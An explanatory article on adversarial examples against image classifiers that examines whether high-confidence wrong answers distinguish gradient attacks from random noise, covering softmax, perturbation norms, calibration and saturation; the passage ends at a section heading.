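# Adversarial examples against image classifiers: how they differ from ordinary noise, and how to test for them

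## Image classifiers, perturbations and softmax confidence

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it, without changing its true class. In the best-known case, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph that a classifier labels correctly, often by too little for a person to notice, and the classifier then labels it incorrectly. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013, and researchers have since published many attacks and defences.

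Ordinary noise, such as that from grainy sensors or poor light, also makes classifiers fail, and a wrong answer alone doesn't show whether noise or an attack caused it. One proposed way to tell them apart is to measure confidence, the probability that the classifier assigns to its own answer. Under this proposal, an attack produces low accuracy with high confidence in the wrong answers, a pattern called the confidence signature, whereas random noise lowers both accuracy and confidence. The proposal needs testing, since some noise produces confident errors and some attacks produce low-confidence ones. A test needs exact definitions of an image, the size of an alteration and confidence, with confidence the hardest to define.

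### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents an *h* by *w* greyscale picture as a vector of *hw* intensities, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A colour picture has three intensities per pixel, so it has 3*hw* numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each. For ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

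The classifier is a function that takes this vector $x$ and computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. A logit can be any real number, so a further function, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

If a classifier gives three classes logits of 5, 3 and 1, the exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 171.2. Dividing each exponential by this total gives softmax probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The classifier predicts class 1, the correct class, with a confidence of 0.87.

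Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of (105, 103, 101) give the same probabilities as (5, 3, 1), because the added 100 cancels. The ratio of any two probabilities is the exponential of the gap between their logits, so a gap of 2 makes one class about seven times as probable as the other, and a gap of 10 makes it about 22,000 times as probable. Modest changes in logits can therefore cause large changes in probability, until the top probability is so close to 1 that it can barely increase.

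### How large a perturbation is

The perturbation $\delta$ is the difference, pixel by pixel, between the altered image and the original. Researchers measure its size mostly with two norms:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2} \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The L2 norm is straight-line distance. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. A third measure, L0, counts the altered pixels. L2 and L-infinity can rank two perturbations in opposite order. Turning one greyscale pixel from black to white has size 1 in both norms. Changing every number in a 224-by-224 colour picture by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file, has an L2 norm of about 1.5 and an L-infinity norm of 0.004. The second change is invisible despite its larger L2 norm, while the first is visible as a speck. Carlini and Wagner decline to pick a best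 norm and say that none matches human perception perfectly. They also report an extreme case in which they made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

Random noise is a perturbation drawn without reference to the model. Gaussian noise adds to each number an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Over $n$ numbers, its L2 norm is very close to $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, but its L-infinity norm has no fixed limit. Among 150,528 draws, the largest is typically around 4.5$\sigma$. Random plus-or-minus-epsilon noise adds either $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ to each number, independently and with equal probability, so its L-infinity norm is exactly $\varepsilon$ and its L2 norm is exactly $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy,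 2014) used this noise as a control in its training experiments, along with noise drawn uniformly from the interval between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Uniform noise has the same L-infinity limit but only about 58% of the L2 norm, so two controls with the same $\varepsilon$ need not be equally strong. Clipping also shrinks the noise on pictures with much pure black or white, because a pixel that is already white, for example, cannot get brighter.

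### How gradient attacks choose the perturbation

An attack uses the model to decide which way to change each pixel, usually guided by the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives the true class $y$. The loss is near zero when $p_y$ is near 1 and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this loss, whereas an attacker who knows the weights keeps them fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase it. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the direction to change every pixel.

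Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights and $L$ the loss. The attack raises or lowers each pixel value by $\varepsilon$, whichever increases the loss. Before clipping, the perturbation therefore has the same L-infinity and L2 norms as coin-toss noise of $\pm\varepsilon$, apart from the effect of any pixels whose gradient is exactly zero. The two differ only in their pattern of signs. A size-matched control is random noise with the same norm as the perturbation being tested, and coin-toss noise is a convenient one for this attack because it matches both norms.

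One large step assumes that the gradient at the original image still points the right way at the end of the step. Projected gradient descent drops the assumption by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

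where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is a projection that brings the image back inside the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. For the L-infinity norm the projection just clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. For L2, the attack follows the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the projection shrinks a perturbation that has grown too long. Attackers often begin from a random point inside the region and repeat the run from several such points. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues saw the loss rise quickly and then level off. When they ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of five example images per dataset, the final losses for an image came out close together.

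In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that with a fixed step size, the loss tends to level off at a value that a better step schedule can beat. They warn against judging an attack's strength by its number of iterations. According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), a strong attack may need to be allowed thousands of iterations to estimate robustness accurately.

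The choice of loss affects the confidence signature. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, so a true-class probability of 0.001 gives the same loss whether one wrong class holds all the rest or fifty wrong classes share it. *Stop Walking in Circles!* therefore goes a little too far in saying that an attack maximises cross-entropy by getting the model to predict any wrong label with maximal confidence. Confident errors do not follow from the attacker's objective alone, so they may reveal something more about adversarial examples.

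The gradient does lean towards a single winner, though. Croce and Hein break it down into the gradients of the separate logits, each multiplied by a weight $a$:

$$a_y = p_y - 1 \ \text{ for the true class}, \qquad a_k = p_k \ \text{ for every other class } k$$

The attack therefore pushes the true logit down and pushes every other logit up in proportion to that class's current probability. With logits of (5, 3, 1), the weights are −0.13 for class 1, 0.12 for class 2 and 0.02 for class 3. Nearly all of the upward push goes to the runner-up, and its share grows as its probability rises. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the model's two highest classes tie. The push is stronger after the image crosses it, because $1 - p_y$ is then larger. If the attack has steps left at that point, it continues well into the wrong class's region.

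### Five readings of the same prediction

Suppose that noise moves the example's logits from (5, 3, 1) to (4, 3.2, 1.3), and that an attack moves them from (5, 3, 1) to (3, 8, 1). The classifier still labels the noisy image correctly, with a confidence of 0.66, but it mislabels the attacked image with a confidence of 0.99. Several other quantities in the literature are also called confidence or used in its place, and they measure these changes differently.

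| Measure | Original (5, 3, 1) | After noise (4, 3.2, 1.3) | After attack (3, 8, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | class 1, right | class 1, right | class 2, wrong |
| Top probability | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Probability of the true class | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.007 |
| Gap between top two probabilities | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| Gap between top two logits | 2.0 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| Entropy (natural logarithm) | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.05 |

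These numbers show the signature in the most favorable case, because the noise caused no error. Stronger noise could move the logits to (3.1, 3.4, 1.5), giving a wrong prediction with confidence 0.53, or to (2, 7, 1), giving a wrong prediction with confidence 0.99. The softmax output depends only on the logits, not on whether noise or an attack produced them. Experiments are needed to determine whether noise in practice causes low-confidence or high-confidence errors. A fair comparison requires damage-matched noise, meaning noise strong enough to lower accuracy as much as the attack does.

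The top probability is the default measure, and "confidence" without qualification refers to it. Cattelan and Silva (2023) note in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* that it is the best possible score for deciding which answers to trust if the softmax outputs equal the true probabilities. Real networks' outputs are not guaranteed to do so. Cattelan and Silva compared measures on 84 ImageNet classifiers and found that the top probability was very poor at identifying some classifiers' mistakes. The error rate of EfficientNet-V2-XL never fell below 5%, however few of its most confident answers they kept. After a simple retuning of the confidence measure, without changing the network, they could keep 55.3% of the answers at an error rate of 2%.

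Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, argue that defining confidence as the top probability makes errors hard to detect. Because it is always the largest of the class probabilities, it tends to be high for errors as well as right answers, and they found that the two groups overlapped considerably on CIFAR-10. They propose using the probability of the true class instead. With *K* classes, the answer must be right if this probability exceeds 1/2 and wrong if it is below 1/*K*. Between those values, the answer can be right or wrong. For example, if the true class has probability 0.4 among three classes, the answer is right when the other two have 0.3 each but wrong when they have 0.55 and 0.05. Computing the measure requires the true label, which an experimenter has but a deployed detector lacks. The measure also differs from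 the confidence signature, because a low true-class probability accompanies errors of every kind, while the signature concerns which classes gained the probability that the true class lost.

The gap between the top two classes, measured in probabilities or logits, indicates how close the classifier is to changing its prediction for the image. Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, measures how widely the probability is spread across classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and $\log K$ when all $K$ classes are equally likely, so high entropy means low confidence.

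With two classes, all confidence measures that don't use the true label rank images in the same order. With three or more, their rankings can differ. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) gives the example of one image with probabilities (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and another with (0.55, 0.23, 0.22). The first has the higher top probability, but the second has the wider gap between its top two probabilities, 0.32 against 0.21. Entropy gives the same ranking as top probability, since lower entropy means higher confidence and the first image has an entropy of 0.72 against 1.00 for the second. Kuboyama then tested the three measures on four pairings of a classifier with a CIFAR test set to see which was best at ranking correct answers ahead of wrong ones. Each measure did best at least once. A result about "confidence" could therefore hold for one measure but not another, which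 gives an experimenter who chooses the measure after seeing the data some freedom over whether the signature appears.

### Temperature and calibration

All of these numbers except the predicted class also depend on the scale of the logits. Dividing all the logits by a positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax changes the probabilities but not which class ranks first. Without any change to the image, setting $T = 2$ reduces the example's original logits to (2.5, 1.5, 0.5) and its confidence from 0.87 to 0.67, about as much as the noise did. Setting $T = 0.5$ instead raises the confidence to 0.98.

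Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that raising a classifier's temperature always raises the entropy of its output, unless all classes are equally probable. They also proved that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes a predicted class. Someone who sees only the probabilities can still apply it by raising each one to the power $1/T$ and dividing the results by their sum.

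However, temperature can change the order of images ranked by confidence. Corbière and colleagues write that temperature scaling leaves this ranking unaffected, which is correct for two classes but not for three. In Kuboyama's three-class example, setting $T = 0.5$ raises one image's top probability from 0.60 to 0.70 and the other's from 0.55 to 0.75, so they swap places. Cattelan and Silva rely on such swaps when they tune the temperature to improve the ordering. Temperature does not change the order of images ranked by the gap between their top two logits, because dividing every logit by the same number scales all the gaps in proportion. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) describes a confidence score based on that gap for this reason. The size of the gap still depends on the scale of the logits, so a fixed threshold such as "a gap above 5" does not carry over from one classifier to another.

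Training can change the scale of the logits as much as any later adjustment. Defensive distillation, an early defence, trained a network with the softmax at a high temperature and then ran it at temperature 1. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) explains that training at temperature $T$ makes the logits $T$ times larger on average, so the finished network is far more confident on every image. With $T = 100$, the value in that paper's tests, we can infer little from high confidence on an attacked image, because the network is highly confident on nearly every image.

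Calibration supplies an outside standard for the scale. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 80 out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. To measure the departure from this ideal, they sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the differences with each bin weighted by its number of images:

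$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

This is the expected calibration error. Suppose 60 images have a confidence of 0.95 and 54 of them are classified correctly, while 40 images have a confidence of 0.65 and 28 are classified correctly. Accuracy is 0.90 in the first bin and 0.70 in the second, so accuracy and confidence differ by 0.05 in each bin, and the expected calibration error is 0.05. Because the formula takes absolute values, the error doesn't show whether the classifier was overconfident, as in the first bin, or underconfident, as in the second. A reliability diagram shows the direction of the error by plotting accuracy against confidence for each bin.

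Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of their day were overconfident. A 110-layer ResNet had a calibration error of 16.53% on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by raising its confidence, and it keeps doing so. Fitting a single temperature on held-out images reduced the calibration error to 1.26% without changing any predictions. Mattei and Loureiro point out that if the held-out set contains no mistakes, the best temperature is zero and every confidence goes to 1. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) adds that fitting a temperature removes differences of scale that can hide real trends between models. The same reasoning applies when comparing confident errors across classifiers.

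Calibration is measured over a population of images, so it doesn't guarantee that a classifier's confidence is right for any single image. A classifier can be perfectly calibrated on clean photographs and still assign 0.99 confidence to a wrong answer on every attacked photograph, because the attacked photographs are a different population. Fitting a temperature on clean images makes the confidence scores of different classifiers comparable before an attack, but the scores may not stay calibrated or comparable under attack or noise.

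### Saturation: different logits that all read as 1.0

The 32-bit format common for neural networks has limited precision, so adding anything smaller than about 0.00000006 to 1 gives 1 again. With two classes, the softmax therefore returns exactly 1.0 for the larger logit once it exceeds the other by about 17 or more.

Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading for Evaluating the Strength of Adversarial Examples*, showed that softmax confidence can hide large differences in logits. They started from a photograph of an arctic fox, which a ResNet-50 classified correctly with a confidence of 0.99, and made three altered versions that the network classified as "radio", each with a confidence of 1. The top logits of these versions were roughly 100, 500 and 4,000, far above those of natural images. The highest logit that the network produced for any genuine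 picture in the ImageNet validation set was about 52, and the highest for the class "radio" was about 23. Softmax confidence doesn't distinguish the three altered images from each other, and barely distinguishes them from an easy photograph.

Those extreme values come from attacks with no limit on the norm of the perturbation. Ozbulak and colleagues required only that the result be a valid image. They say that adding a distance term to the optimisation would not change the logit results, but an attack confined to a small $\varepsilon$ can raise the logits far less, and a logit of 4,000 is not typical of one. The masking does not depend on such extremes. For a 2019 follow-up, *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve ran an iterated gradient sign attack and a Carlini and Wagner attack for 100 steps each and tracked 1,000 adversarial examples.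 Average confidence jumped to 100% after a couple of steps, while the top logit kept rising. They also found that the usual range of logits differs between datasets, network designs and classes within one network, so a logit can only be judged high by comparison with genuine images of the same predicted class. They set a cut-off for each class at three interquartile ranges above the upper quartile, which wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of genuine images on any of the five networks they tried.

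Saturation can also hide an attack's strength when confidence is low. Ozbulak and colleagues built attacks that raise the logits of two wrong classes together. Logits of (100, 99.5, 5) give a top probability of 0.62, as a blurry or ambiguous picture might, even though the two leading logits are very large. In their experiment, confidence stayed near 0.6 throughout the attack, while the images, made with one network (VGG-16), became steadily better at fooling another (ResNet-50). Such an image lies near the decision boundary between two wrong classes, far from the true class. The gap between the top two logits is also small, so using it in place of confidence does not help. The near-zero probability of the true class and the raw logits both show that the image is not an ordinary borderline case.

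Saturation can also make the attack itself fail. If a classifier gives the true class a probability that rounds to 1, every weight in the gradient formula rounds to zero and the attacker has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Projected gradient descent failed at first because almost every gradient entry was exactly zero. They then divided the logits by constants of up to 1,000, which doesn't change the classifier's decisions, and the same attack gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness. A network that appears to resist attack and remain confident may therefore only have large logits.

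### Ceiling: clean confidence with no room to rise

The confidence signature often appears in the form "accuracy falls and confidence rises". On many classifiers a rise is arithmetically impossible to see. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, a paper on protecting classifiers from copying, measured the confidence of three trained networks on unaltered test images:

| Test images | Network | Median top probability | Gap between top two logits: 10th percentile, median, 90th percentile |
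|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | ResNet-56 | above 0.99999 | 3.9, 14.4, 21.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 200 classes | ResNet-50 | 0.9996 | 1.1, 8.3, 17.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | ResNet-110 | 0.994 | 0.7, 5.5, 15.0 |

On the median CIFAR-10 image, the network's confidence is already so close to 1 that it can rise by at most 0.00001. On at least a tenth of the clean images, the logit gap is 21 or more, and the confidence rounds to exactly 1.0 in 32-bit arithmetic. If an attack made this network choose the wrong class with 0.97 confidence, that would count as a fall in confidence, even though the network would still be confidently wrong. On such a network, the signature can only hold if it is defined as high confidence in the wrong class, compared with what matched noise produces, rather than as a rise in confidence.

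If the claim means "the probability of the wrong class rises", it avoids the problem that confidence cannot exceed 1, but it becomes trivial. When the true class starts at 0.99999, every other class starts at 0.00001 or less, so whichever class the model ends up predicting must have gained probability, whether noise or an attack caused the error.

The ceiling does not apply to every network. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, examined three more recent designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, and found them underconfident on clean ImageNet pictures. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 0.094. If the underconfidence runs through all the confidence bins, its average confidence was around 0.77, which leaves plenty of room for it to rise. This is hard to reconcile with Ullah and Khojasteh's conclusion, based on three networks, that extreme confidence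 follows from a model's quality and not from its number of classes. Hekler and colleagues made the better comparison, testing six designs on the same images, and found that the more accurate designs had larger calibration errors, toward underconfidence. How a network was trained evidently matters a good deal. The signature could therefore vary between networks, since the same attack could raise average confidence on a ConvNeXt and lower it on a ResNet-56, even with equally confident errors on both.

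### Averages over mistakes and averages over everything

Papers on attacks often report average confidence only for misclassified images. For instance, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples, after which it misclassified 17.9% of new ones, with an average confidence of 81.4% on those errors. That average leaves out the attacked images the network classified correctly. Comparing it with the network's average confidence on all clean images would be misleading, because the clean average includes correct classifications.

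An attack can produce higher average confidence than noise over mistakes alone, but lower average confidence over all images. Suppose a classifier has an average confidence of 0.95 on 100 clean images. With mild noise, it misclassifies 4 of them with an average confidence of 0.60 and classifies the other 96 correctly with an average of 0.93. Under an attack, it misclassifies 90 with an average of 0.90 and classifies 10 correctly with an average of 0.55. Over mistakes alone, average confidence is higher under the attack than with noise, 0.90 against 0.60. Over all the images, it is lower, about 0.87 against 0.92. A writer could quote either comparison as evidence for or against the signature.

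The groups of mistakes also differ in which images they contain. Mild noise presumably causes mistakes on images that were already close to a decision boundary. Ullah and Khojasteh's networks had some of these even when they were most overconfident. The top two logits were less than 1 apart on 2.4% of CIFAR-10 images, 9.4% of Tiny-ImageNet images and 13.4% of CIFAR-100 images, which means a top probability of at most 0.73 before any perturbation. A strong attack causes mistakes on easy and hard images alike. If its mistakes are more confident than those caused by noise, part of the difference may come from the images rather than the perturbation.

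## The view that a confident wrong answer marks an adversarial example

A confident wrong answer marks an adversarial example only if attacks produce confident errors and random noise of comparable strength does not. The first papers on adversarial examples showed that attacks produce confident errors on several networks. They also showed that noise causes very few errors, but not that the errors it does cause are made with low confidence.

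### The first comparison with random noise

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, attacked small networks trained on MNIST, whose digits are 28 by 28 pixels. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, their attack looks for the smallest perturbation $r$ that makes the classifier $f$ answer $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

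The last condition keeps every pixel between black and white. The problem generally can't be solved exactly for a neural network, so they approximated a solution with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method. They minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for label $l$, and searched over the weight to keep the perturbation small.

They give sizes as the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the L2 norm divided by $\sqrt{784} = 28$. On this scale the size of Gaussian noise is its standard deviation, so noise and attack compare directly. These are the results for three networks on their own training images:

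| Network | Errors on clean images | Average perturbation size at which the attack fooled it on every image | Errors with noise of size 0.1 | Errors with noise of size 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0% | 0.058 | 0% | 5% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 0.065 | 0% | 4.3% |
| Autoencoder with softmax | 0.57% | 0.086 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

For the first network, noise almost twice the size of the adversarial perturbations caused no errors, and noise five times their size caused errors on one image in twenty. Szegedy and colleagues also tried noise of size 1, as large as the whole range from black to white. The digits became hardly readable, but accuracy was 51%, compared with about 10% for guessing. They don't say which network produced that figure.

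The attack's 100% error rate is less impressive than it looks, because the search went on until it had fooled the network on every image. The size of the perturbation is the real measurement. A fairer contest comes from their second experiment, in which they computed perturbations for one network and showed the altered test digits to two others. One of these had trained on the same half of the MNIST training images as the first network, and the other had trained on the other half. Nobody had fitted the perturbations to either of them, so nothing guaranteed success:

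| Perturbation | Errors, network trained on the same half | Errors, network trained on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Gaussian noise, size 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial, made for the first network, size 0.062 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Gaussian noise, size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| The same adversarial perturbations, enlarged to size 0.1 | 98% | 43% |

At size 0.1, perturbations made for another network caused about 16 times as many errors as noise of the same size, even in the network that shared no training images with the one they were made for. The amount of change to the pixels therefore doesn't explain the difference between an attack and noise.

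However, Szegedy and colleagues compared only accuracy and did not report confidence for either condition. The classifier may well have mislabeled the original adversarial examples with low confidence, because the attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The resulting images should lie just past a decision boundary, where the top two classes nearly tie.

### High confidence enters the definition

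A year later Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial examples as slightly perturbed inputs that make a model give a wrong answer "with high confidence". They had figures to support the phrase. The fast gradient sign method uses its whole allowance of $\varepsilon$ on every image instead of stopping at the boundary, and most of the errors it caused were far from hesitant:

| Classifier | Test images | $\varepsilon$ | Errors under attack | Average confidence in the wrong answer |
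|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A maxout network is a neural network in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. The $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 applies to preprocessed CIFAR-10 images, so it isn't a tenth of the range from black to white.

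The paper's best-known picture shows the same effect on one photograph. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an attack with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, too small a change to see, the label was "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The figure also shows the perturbation by itself, which looks like coloured static and was labelled "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. The perturbation alone is not a noise control, which would need the panda with random noise of the same size added.

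The RBF network in the last row is a different kind of classifier, whose units respond strongly only to inputs near a stored pattern. It got more than half of the attacked digits wrong, yet Goodfellow and colleagues call such networks "naturally immune to adversarial examples" because their confidence is low when they are fooled. (A ten-class softmax can't give a top probability below 10%, so the 1.2% confidence must come from another kind of output.) The network is badly vulnerable if judged by accuracy alone, but its errors hardly count under a definition that requires high confidence.

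Later writers disagree about whether to keep the high-confidence requirement. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* keeps it, describing examples altered to make a classifier put them in the wrong class with high confidence. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) instead quotes a later definition, also credited to Goodfellow and colleagues, which has no such requirement and says only that an attacker has "intentionally designed" the input "to cause the model to make a mistake". The claim that adversarial examples cause confident errors can be tested only under the later definition, which is close to the one used here, because requiring high confidence makes the claim true by definition.

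Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the attack's power to the nearly linear way networks add up many small changes. When the signs of those changes are random, the changes mostly cancel, which would explain why noise causes few errors but not how confident those errors are. One of the two papers gives accuracy under attack and under noise, and the other gives accuracy and confidence under attack, but neither gives the average confidence of the mistakes a network makes on real images with random noise added.

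The closest evidence is in an appendix, where Goodfellow and colleagues fed a maxout network trained on digits 10,000 images of pure Gaussian noise. They counted an error whenever the network gave any digit a probability above 0.5. That happened on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 made the same kind of error on 93.4% of 1,000 noise images, with an average confidence of 84.4%. These are "rubbish class" examples, which KDnuggets separates from adversarial ones because they belong to no class. They show that random input can produce high confidence, which should trouble anyone who relies on the signature, but they don't refute it, since accuracy can't fall on an image that has no right answer.

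### Balaban's proposal for reCAPTCHA

The plainest statement of this view appeared outside the research literature, in the Lambda Labs blog post *Google is probably using Adversarial Noise for reCAPTCHA*. A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Google's reCAPTCHA v2 shows a grid of pictures and asks the visitor to click every square that contains, say, a car. Stephen Balaban, a co-founder of the computing company Lambda Labs, failed three rounds in a row and noticed a strange texture on some of the pictures. In the post, he proposed that Google was adding adversarial perturbations to defeat automated solvers.

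His first evidence was an informal test of the online demonstration of Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service. He gave it two pictures of cars, one clean and one textured. It labelled the clean one a car and the textured one "nature" or "old", both with very high confidence.

Balaban recognises that two pictures are not enough to settle the question and says a test would need a few hundred. He would look for a significant drop in a network's ability to recognise the images together with "a corresponding increase in its confidence in the wrong answer", a combination he calls the signature of an adversarial example. He hypothesises that the "mystery noise" should cause common networks trained on ImageNet to give wrong answers with high confidence, while the control, Gaussian noise in the three colour channels, should lower accuracy only slightly and also lower confidence.

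The experiment he sketches is simple:

1. Collect 100 clean images from reCAPTCHA.
2. Collect 100 images with the mystery noise.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the 100 clean images, to make a third set.
4. Train three networks (AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152) on ImageNet.
5. Have each network classify all 300 images, and compare the three sets.

If the hypothesis held, he would be comfortable calling the noise adversarial. The post reports no results and invites readers to run the study themselves.

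Google would have added the texture on purpose whether or not it was adversarial in Balaban's sense, so the test has to determine whether somebody computed the texture from a model or drew it without reference to one. Nobody outside Google knows which model that would have been. The three networks are stand-ins, and the test works only if the perturbations also fool them. In the experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, perturbations at their original size fooled a network trained on different images only 5.9% of the time. A negative result would therefore leave the matter open, while a positive one would be informative, provided the noise control was fair. Balaban doesn't say how strong the Gaussian noise should be, and weak enough noise will always lower accuracy "only slightly".

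Balaban also uses "confidence" in an unusual sense. He counts a network as confident when the softmax puts most of its probability on only a few classes, which is closer to low entropy than to a high top probability. A network that gives three of ImageNet's 1,000 classes a third each would count as confident, with an entropy of 1.1 against a maximum of 6.9, even though its top probability is only 0.33.

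### Why the signature needs both measurements

The appeal of the proposal is that it combines two measurements, each of which fails without the other. The view predicts the following pattern:

| Images | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | high | high |
| Mild random noise | slightly lower | lower |
| Strong random noise | low | low |
| Adversarial perturbation | low | high |

Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the last two rows. If a network scores 51% on a batch of altered digits, the batch could contain an attack that worked half the time or noise as strong as the heaviest that Szegedy and colleagues tried. Knowing the size of the perturbation would help, but measuring it requires the clean originals, which nobody outside Google has for reCAPTCHA.

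Confidence alone can't separate the last row from the first. A score of 0.99 wouldn't work as an alarm on a network like Ullah and Khojasteh's ResNet-56, which is nearly certain about most clean images. That score looks suspicious when the answer is known to be wrong, so the test needs true labels. It also needs a clean comparison set, because networks make some confident mistakes on unaltered photographs.

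So the signature is a property of a labelled batch of images, compared with other batches. An investigator can use it to find out what kind of perturbation somebody has applied. It can't serve as a detector for a single unlabelled image, though people easily confuse the two uses.

### Two readings of "confidence in the wrong class rises"

Balaban's wording also conflates two observations. His definition refers to an increase in confidence in the wrong answer, while his hypothesis refers to a highly confident wrong answer. Only the second can be used to distinguish an attack from noise.

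Taken literally, the increase is a rise in the wrong class's probability from its value on the clean image. Any error produces such a rise if the network starts out nearly certain of the true class, and most errors do on other networks too. Suppose a perturbation changes the prediction from the true class $y$ to a wrong class $k$, and let $p_k$ and $p'_k$ be the probabilities of $k$ before and after. With $K$ classes, $p_k$ is at most 1/2 because $k$ did not win before, and $p'_k$ is at least $1/K$ because $k$ wins afterwards. The probability must therefore have risen if $p_k$ was below $1/K$ or $p'_k$ is above 1/2, and most errors meet at least one of these conditions. There are no exceptions with only two classes. With three, the probabilities could shift from (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) to (0.30, 0.36, 0.34), so that the second class wins even though its probability has fallen. Such an exception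 requires both a strong runner-up on the clean image and a wrong prediction with very low confidence.

In the running example of logits (5, 3, 1), class 2 started with a probability of 0.12. Strong noise raised it to 0.53, and the attack raised it to 0.99. Reporting only that "confidence in the wrong class rose" would be accurate for both perturbations but would not distinguish them.

The other observation is how high the winning probability gets, which is where 0.53 and 0.99 differ. The panda example illustrates both observations. The probability of "gibbon" was at most 42.3% on the clean photograph, because "panda" had the other 57.7%, so it rose by at least 57 points to reach 99.3%. An ordinary error could also have produced a large rise, so the more striking number is the final 99.3%.

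Balaban's mystery-noise pictures are different photographs from his clean ones and have no clean versions, so nobody can compute how much a class's probability rose on a given picture. His design allows only the useful measurement, which compares a network's top probabilities on the mystery-noise pictures it got wrong with those on the Gaussian-noise pictures it got wrong.

A confident error is stronger evidence of an attack when noise rarely produces one. Suppose an attack causes errors with confidence above 0.9 on 60 images in 100, and noise does so on 5. A confident error is then 12 times as likely under the attack as under noise, which is good evidence. If noise does so on 30 images in 100, the ratio is only 2, and an investigator who suspects an attack should stay undecided. The view is strongest when someone has measured the rate for noise on the same network, using noise that does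 similar damage. Without that measurement, the inference relies on an assumption about how often noise causes confident errors.

### The inference applied to 52 noisy images

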